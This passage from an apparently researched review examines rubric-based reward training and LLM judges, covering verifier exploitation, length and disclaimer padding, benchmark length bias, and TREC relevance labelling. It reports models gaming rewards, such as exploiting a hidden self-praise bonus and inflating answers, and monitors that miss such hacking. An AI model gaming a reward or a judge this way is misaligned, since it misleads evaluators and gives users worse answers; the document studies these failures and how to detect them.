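In most of the remaining errors, the verifier accepted a related concept or an incomplete list. The 21.1% are cases of the old confusion between topicality and relevance. A verifier that makes this mistake would accept the discussion of limescale in kettle response 2 as a statement of what the warranty covers. GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both.

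These figures assume that the three judges are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with experts' on about 3,200 medical criteria, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The three judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o mini scored 76.3. The strong verifier therefore matches the experts as well as the judges do, and its exploitation rate of 15–21% may partly reflect ordinary disagreement. The rise under GPT-4o mini is harder to explain this way, because the same judges applied the same standard throughout.

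### Higher rubric scores, worse responses

Even a perfect verifier can only reward what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical run with the strong verifier by having the three reference judges compare responses from the trained and original models. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

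| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A response can lose points for relevance while answering the question more completely than before, as kettle response 5 might. The judges' instructions define relevance as staying focused on the question, and a 4 as "mostly on-topic with some drift or padding". The average response nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so the lower scores for relevance and conciseness probably reflect much of the same padding.

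The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This makes their preference for the original model less surprising, since without that instruction they might have penalized the errors less. The loss of factual correctness would still be a fault in medical advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the balance between criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and criteria that reward the absence of a fault. An LLM classifier sorted 12,956 criteria, and presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight while absence criteria carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met (by weight) rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, which are the easiest thing to add without knowing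 any medicine, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

A simple calculation shows why such a rubric encourages length. Suppose one more sentence has a probability p of meeting another criterion worth w points, and a probability q of containing an error that costs v points. Adding it raises the expected reward if

p × w > q × v

With p = 0.1, w = 1 and q = 0.3, the sentence is three times as likely to add an error as to earn a point. Adding it still raises the expected score if the penalty for an error, v, is less than a third of a point. If no criterion covers errors, v is 0, and adding any sentence with a chance of earning a point raises the expected score.

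The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For the same prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to write longer responses with more false claims, while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by training a model on a more balanced rubric. Such a rubric is also difficult to write, because listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways the answer could go wrong.

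### Catching the problem during training

The verifier's reward doesn't show when to stop training, since it usually keeps rising. Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint would help, but Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In each main training run, this measure's correlation with the reference judges' reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure can't detect faults in the rubric, though, because learning to satisfy a faulty rubric also narrows the gap.

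Wang and colleagues developed an agent that searches training logs for the step at which reward hacking begins. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the hidden bonus. Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent was off by an average of 20 steps from the reference step in the six runs where the model being trained had exploited the bonus. A monitor that used the same model but examined each sampled step separately found no reward hacking in three of those six runs.

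The likely reason is that a line such as "I hope this fully meets your needs" looks harmless in a single response, but becomes suspicious when hardly any early responses contain it and most late ones do. Each of the six runs had one artificial bias, while a real judge has many weaker ones that a model may exploit together, so the agent would probably do worse outside the experiment. The average error also doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run.

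### Hiding part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns one imperfect list of criteria too well. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts dropout, a remedy for overfitting in neural networks, by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out, while a response that is better in many ways still tends to score higher.

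GPT-4o mini served as the judge for training Qwen3 models, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their responses on two benchmarks that were not part of the training, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the two judges' scores for Qwen3-8B on the medical benchmark rose together until about step 240. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would not produce this divergence, but a judge whose errors changed along with the responses could.

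| Qwen3-8B, scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, highest score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, highest score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. The highest scores are almost the same with and without it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

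Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria by their embeddings and dropping each group as a unit, so that all three would be dropped together 50% of the time. This improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject.

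Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues did train Qwen3-4B on the medical task twice with ordinary dropout, and its scores late in training were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The reported gain of 3.0 points from ordinary dropout uses the better run, while the reported advantage of 2.8 points for grouped dropout over ordinary dropout uses the worse one. Averaging the two runs of each kind reduces that advantage to about 0.9 points. The 7-point science gain for the largest model is more convincing, but the medical gains are small enough that they could be chance.

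*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training. This could complement dropout, since hiding criteria at random can't penalize errors that the rubric never covered.

### Real gains from rubric training

The strongest evidence that training on rubrics can also improve a model comes from human judgments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had machine learning experts compare research plans written by a 30-billion-parameter model before and after such training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of annotations (plus or minus 5.3 points) and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They noted that the trained model's plans often included more rigorous evaluations, while the original's were simpler but were often vague or broke explicit constraints. Because people judged the plans,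 this modest improvement can't come from exploiting an LLM judge's biases.

Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, are also positive. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when the reward contained no artificial bias, and fell to 36.1 when it included a bonus for self-praise. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues with the strong verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In the same run, judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Criteria that reward the presence of content carry 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so part of the gain may come from the model saying more.

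Training with the weak verifier also raised the HealthBench score, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the whole gain, but GPT-4o mini's own scores did not indicate that training should stop there.

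## Use in public rankings and evaluation campaigns

Developers have a reason to raise a score used in public rankings even if they never train against it directly, because a high place helps promote a new model. The best-known rankings by LLM judges date from 2023 and 2024. The best evidence for automatic relevance scores comes from annual competitions between search systems.

### Win rates and the length effect

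AlpacaEval compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with baseline responses from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees each pair in random order and gives the probability that the model's response is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the score as an average:

win rate = 100 × average probability that the judge prefers the model's response

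If the judge gives a model probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating the baseline on three prompts, the model's win rate is the average, 60%. The baseline responses come from another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody has checked that they are correct. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the judge rates the model about as good as GPT-4 Turbo. It does not show what share of the model's responses are relevant, because one response can still win when both miss the question.

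Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes a similar ranking, in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses to 500 prompts with a baseline from an early version of GPT-4 and chooses one of five verdicts. MT-Bench, whose paired answers researchers use to test judges, is also a ranking. A GPT-4 judge scores responses to its 80 questions from 1 to 10, without a baseline, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

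AlpacaEval's designers knew that the judge liked long responses, but left this alone because people had similar preferences in their data. Dubois and colleagues later measured the effect by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent, with the length-controlled ones in brackets:

| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
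|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 (41.9) | 50.0 (50.0) | 64.3 (51.6) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 (23.0) | 18.3 (23.7) | 24.6 (23.2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 (21.6) | 15.8 (30.2) | 23.2 (33.8) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 (18.2) | 15.7 (25.3) | 24.4 (30.3) |

One extra line in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal responses from 22.9% to 64.3%. The figures in brackets come from a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

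P(win) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d) + q)

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The difference in length, in standard deviations, is d, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh levels off, making a very long response even longer changes the length term little. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, as if both responses were equally long.

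Suppose m + q is −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the predicted probability of a win is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appeared to be ahead only because its response was longer.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Both figures are very high, probably in part because the models on the leaderboard differed widely in quality. The evidence for the improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

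The correction also didn't completely remove the effect of length. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still spanned 12 points, down from 15, though some of that range may be fair. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one small model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length instructions. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for length varies between families of judges, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

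The first version of the length correction created a new loophole. When Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate was 25.9% with the correction, compared with 3.7% without it. Adding a penalty on the length term reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

### A floor for relevance

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that a fixed response unrelated to any prompt reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. A high correlation with human votes therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark gives irrelevant responses low scores. Benchmark designers have to test this directly, for example with the random-pairing baseline or by submitting the same response to every prompt.

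It isn't clear which checks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench adopted afterwards. One later safeguard is the Auto-Judge track at TREC, an annual series of competitions for search systems. The track tests LLM judges on a closed platform, using some systems built to expose the judges' weaknesses, as Dietz, Li and colleagues describe in *Insider Knowledge* (2026).

### Rankings in use in 2026

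AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest. Its judge and baseline date from 2023, and OpenTrain, a site that checks whether research code still runs, found in August 2026 that nobody had updated AlpacaEval's code for almost a year. Researchers, including Pyatkin and colleagues, still used it in 2025 to test trained models.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks models by its users' votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models throughout early October, including Mistral Large 4 in the text ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which the site published under an earlier name, calculates ratings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. Each model has a strength θ, and

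P(A beats B) = logistic(θ_A − θ_B)

The site converts strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings. In one of its examples, o3 has a rating of 1079 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1061. On the usual chess scale, that gap means voters would prefer o3 about 53% of the time, so a higher rank can reflect a very small difference.

The formula can include terms for length, as AlpacaEval's does, and for formatting. LMArena provides code for this kind of "style-controlled" ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human votes, which corrects for response length, Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text) and loading time.

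Correcting human votes for answer length is harder to justify than correcting a judge model's verdicts, because a person who votes for a longer answer may want the detail. Correcting votes for loading time is easier to justify, because loading time has nothing to do with the text.

Even with these corrections, a vote is not a measure of relevance, because voters respond to relevance, truth, tone and format together. In rankings that include IFBench, a response earns credit for meeting constraints even if it barely answers the request.

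### Search systems ranked by people and by GPT-4o

The US standards institute NIST, which organizes TREC, has employed people to judge search results since the 1990s. In 2024, TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation also tried automatic labels. These labels measured the relevance of retrieved passages to a query, so the results only indirectly concern the relevance of responses.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of label on 77 submissions from 19 teams. GPT-4o graded passages from 0 to 3, and NIST's assessors independently graded passages for 27 of the same queries. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of the submissions was:

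| Score | Ranking over all 27 queries | Average ranking on a single query |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

nDCG@20 is the total credit for relevant passages among the first 20, with more credit for those near the top, divided by the total for the best possible order. Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first 100.

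GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. Judging the same passages, it marked an average of 108 per query as irrelevant, while they marked 172. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which an assessor considered irrelevant. The assessors also made apparent mistakes. For a query asking why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage.

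Automatic relevance labels can also rank systems well despite agreeing poorly with human labels. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, compared 42 sets of automatic labels for 25 queries from an earlier TREC track. The sets had a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.29 with human labels, but their system rankings had a tau of 0.83 to 0.95 with the human ranking. One set, from the small model Llama-3-8B, had a kappa of 0 for separating perfectly relevant passages from the rest, yet its tau was 0.94.

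Whether automatic labels are adequate also depends on the score computed from them. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found them usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 but inadequate for precision or recall over the first ten results. Specialized fields often have few relevant documents, so a lenient judge can easily mark enough irrelevant documents as relevant to distort a simple count.

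### Close contests and circular evaluation

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels could replace human ones for ranking systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that this holds mainly when the systems differ greatly in quality. Among the 20 best submissions, tau fell to 0.51, meaning the automatic and human rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. One submission, designed to do well with an automatic judge, came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one.

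They also simulated what would happen if every team used the judge in its own system. They reordered each submission's passages by GPT-4o's official labels, then scored the new order with the same labels:

| Systems compared | Tau with the human ranking, as submitted | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
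| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 when scored with the automatic judge's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The judge had become part of the systems, so its scores mostly measured how closely each system agreed with it.

The negative figure for the top five means little because five systems form only ten pairs, and a random ranking would have a tau of −0.40 or lower about 24% of the time. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor before the reordering and fell only slightly. Some of the decline probably occurred because the reordering made the systems more alike, which makes them harder to rank even with an unbiased judge. The clearest evidence of circularity is the gap between 0.95 and 0.72.

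The reordering also improved the systems according to the human labels. Because a good judge can improve a search system, even honest developers have a reason to include one. As more of them do, the same judge becomes less useful for determining which system is best.

A judge can favor related systems even without sharing exact labels. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that models that normally reorder search results, when used as judges, rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. The effect may be smaller for ordinary responses. In the AlpacaEval study, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the same five models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral put itself first. However, Mistral gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% and 28.2% from the other two.

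### From passages to whole answers

The 2025 campaign had longer requests and newer judge models. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) combined labels from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open models. The combined labels again ranked search systems much as people did, but there was more disagreement between the labels and people on single requests. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic relevance grades, the best of which reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human grades.

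The campaign also scored written answers. Several LLMs drafted a list of facts for each request and marked some as vital, and NIST's assessors then edited the list. An answer's score was the share of the vital facts it fully stated. For the kettle question, the vital fact would be that the warranty excludes limescale damage, so general talk about limescale would score 0. This score therefore tests relevance better than topical similarity does, although it doesn't penalize padding.

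For 20 submissions, people both edited the list of facts and decided which ones each answer stated. GPT-4.1 then made the second decision, using the same lists. In the fully automatic version, nobody edited the lists, and LLMs also chose the source passages. Five of the submissions show how the scores changed:

| Submission | People check the answers | GPT-4.1 checks the answers | Fully automatic |
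|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

GPT-4.1 gave all 20 submissions higher scores than people did. The increase varied from 0.03 to 0.16, which reversed the order of the first two submissions in the table and of the next two. Across all submissions, agreement with the human ranking was still strongest when GPT-4.1 only checked the answers, and weakest when the whole process was automatic. People therefore seem to add more by choosing the source passages and editing the list of facts than by checking every answer.

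### Knowing how the evaluation works

Dietz and colleagues measured how much a system can gain from knowing the details of its evaluation. Their system wrote reports in response to 19 requests from another TREC track. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the reports and also judged them, using lists of facts that people had compiled without help from an LLM. The three kinds of knowledge had different effects:

- Knowing the general method, their system scored between 16% and 100% higher than a similar one built for a different evaluation, depending on the measure. This is weak evidence because the two systems also differed in other ways.
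- Using the judge's exact prompts to filter sentences improved the score for citations by 18% to 20%, but usually lowered the share of facts covered, because filtering only removed text.
- Having the list of facts raised the share of facts covered by 44% to 59%. Together with the prompts, it produced scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on all the main measures.

The near-perfect scores are an extreme case, because the system received the exact list. But a system could guess much of an LLM-written list, and in one example it guessed one of the human-written questions.

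The higher scores didn't clearly correspond to better reports. The researchers compared two reports on the same topic, one written with the extra knowledge and one without, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. But one of them trusted the citations more in the report written with the extra knowledge, so part of the gain may be real.

Results from TREC 2025 suggest that filtering can hide differences between systems. In one track, filtering raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and every version of the system then scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human ratings of citations ranged more widely, from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the human and automatic scores are not directly comparable.

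Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers see neither the judge's prompts nor the list of facts. For example, a kettle manufacturer choosing between chatbot suppliers could tell them that it wants short, accurate answers about the warranty, but withhold the test questions and the grading prompt.

### Evidence from working products

There seems to be very little published data on how well relevance or scope scores work in live products. Bing has used LLM labels alongside expert human ones for most of its offline metrics since late 2022, according to a statement quoted by Upadhyay and colleagues. Offline metrics assess stored queries and results, so Bing's use of these labels doesn't show how often a monitor catches a bad response to a customer.

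Arena may come closest to field data. In October 2026, it introduced an "Alignment Index", which uses real agent sessions to track unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete. Unauthorized actions are related to scope, but the index doesn't cover the simpler question of whether a warranty assistant answers warranty questions and declines requests for tax advice.

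To fill this gap, a company would have to publish a random sample of real conversations with human labels and its monitor's original scores. The sample would need to include conversations the monitor passed, because complaints and flagged responses alone can't show how many failures it missed.

Real rankings can reveal patterns that nobody would produce in a laboratory, but they rarely identify the cause. When AlpacaEval introduced its length correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while a Mistral-based model that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight. Many of the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, but it is equally consistent with developers having wanted thorough answers and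 never looked at the leaderboard. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with and without the judge's preference in the reward.
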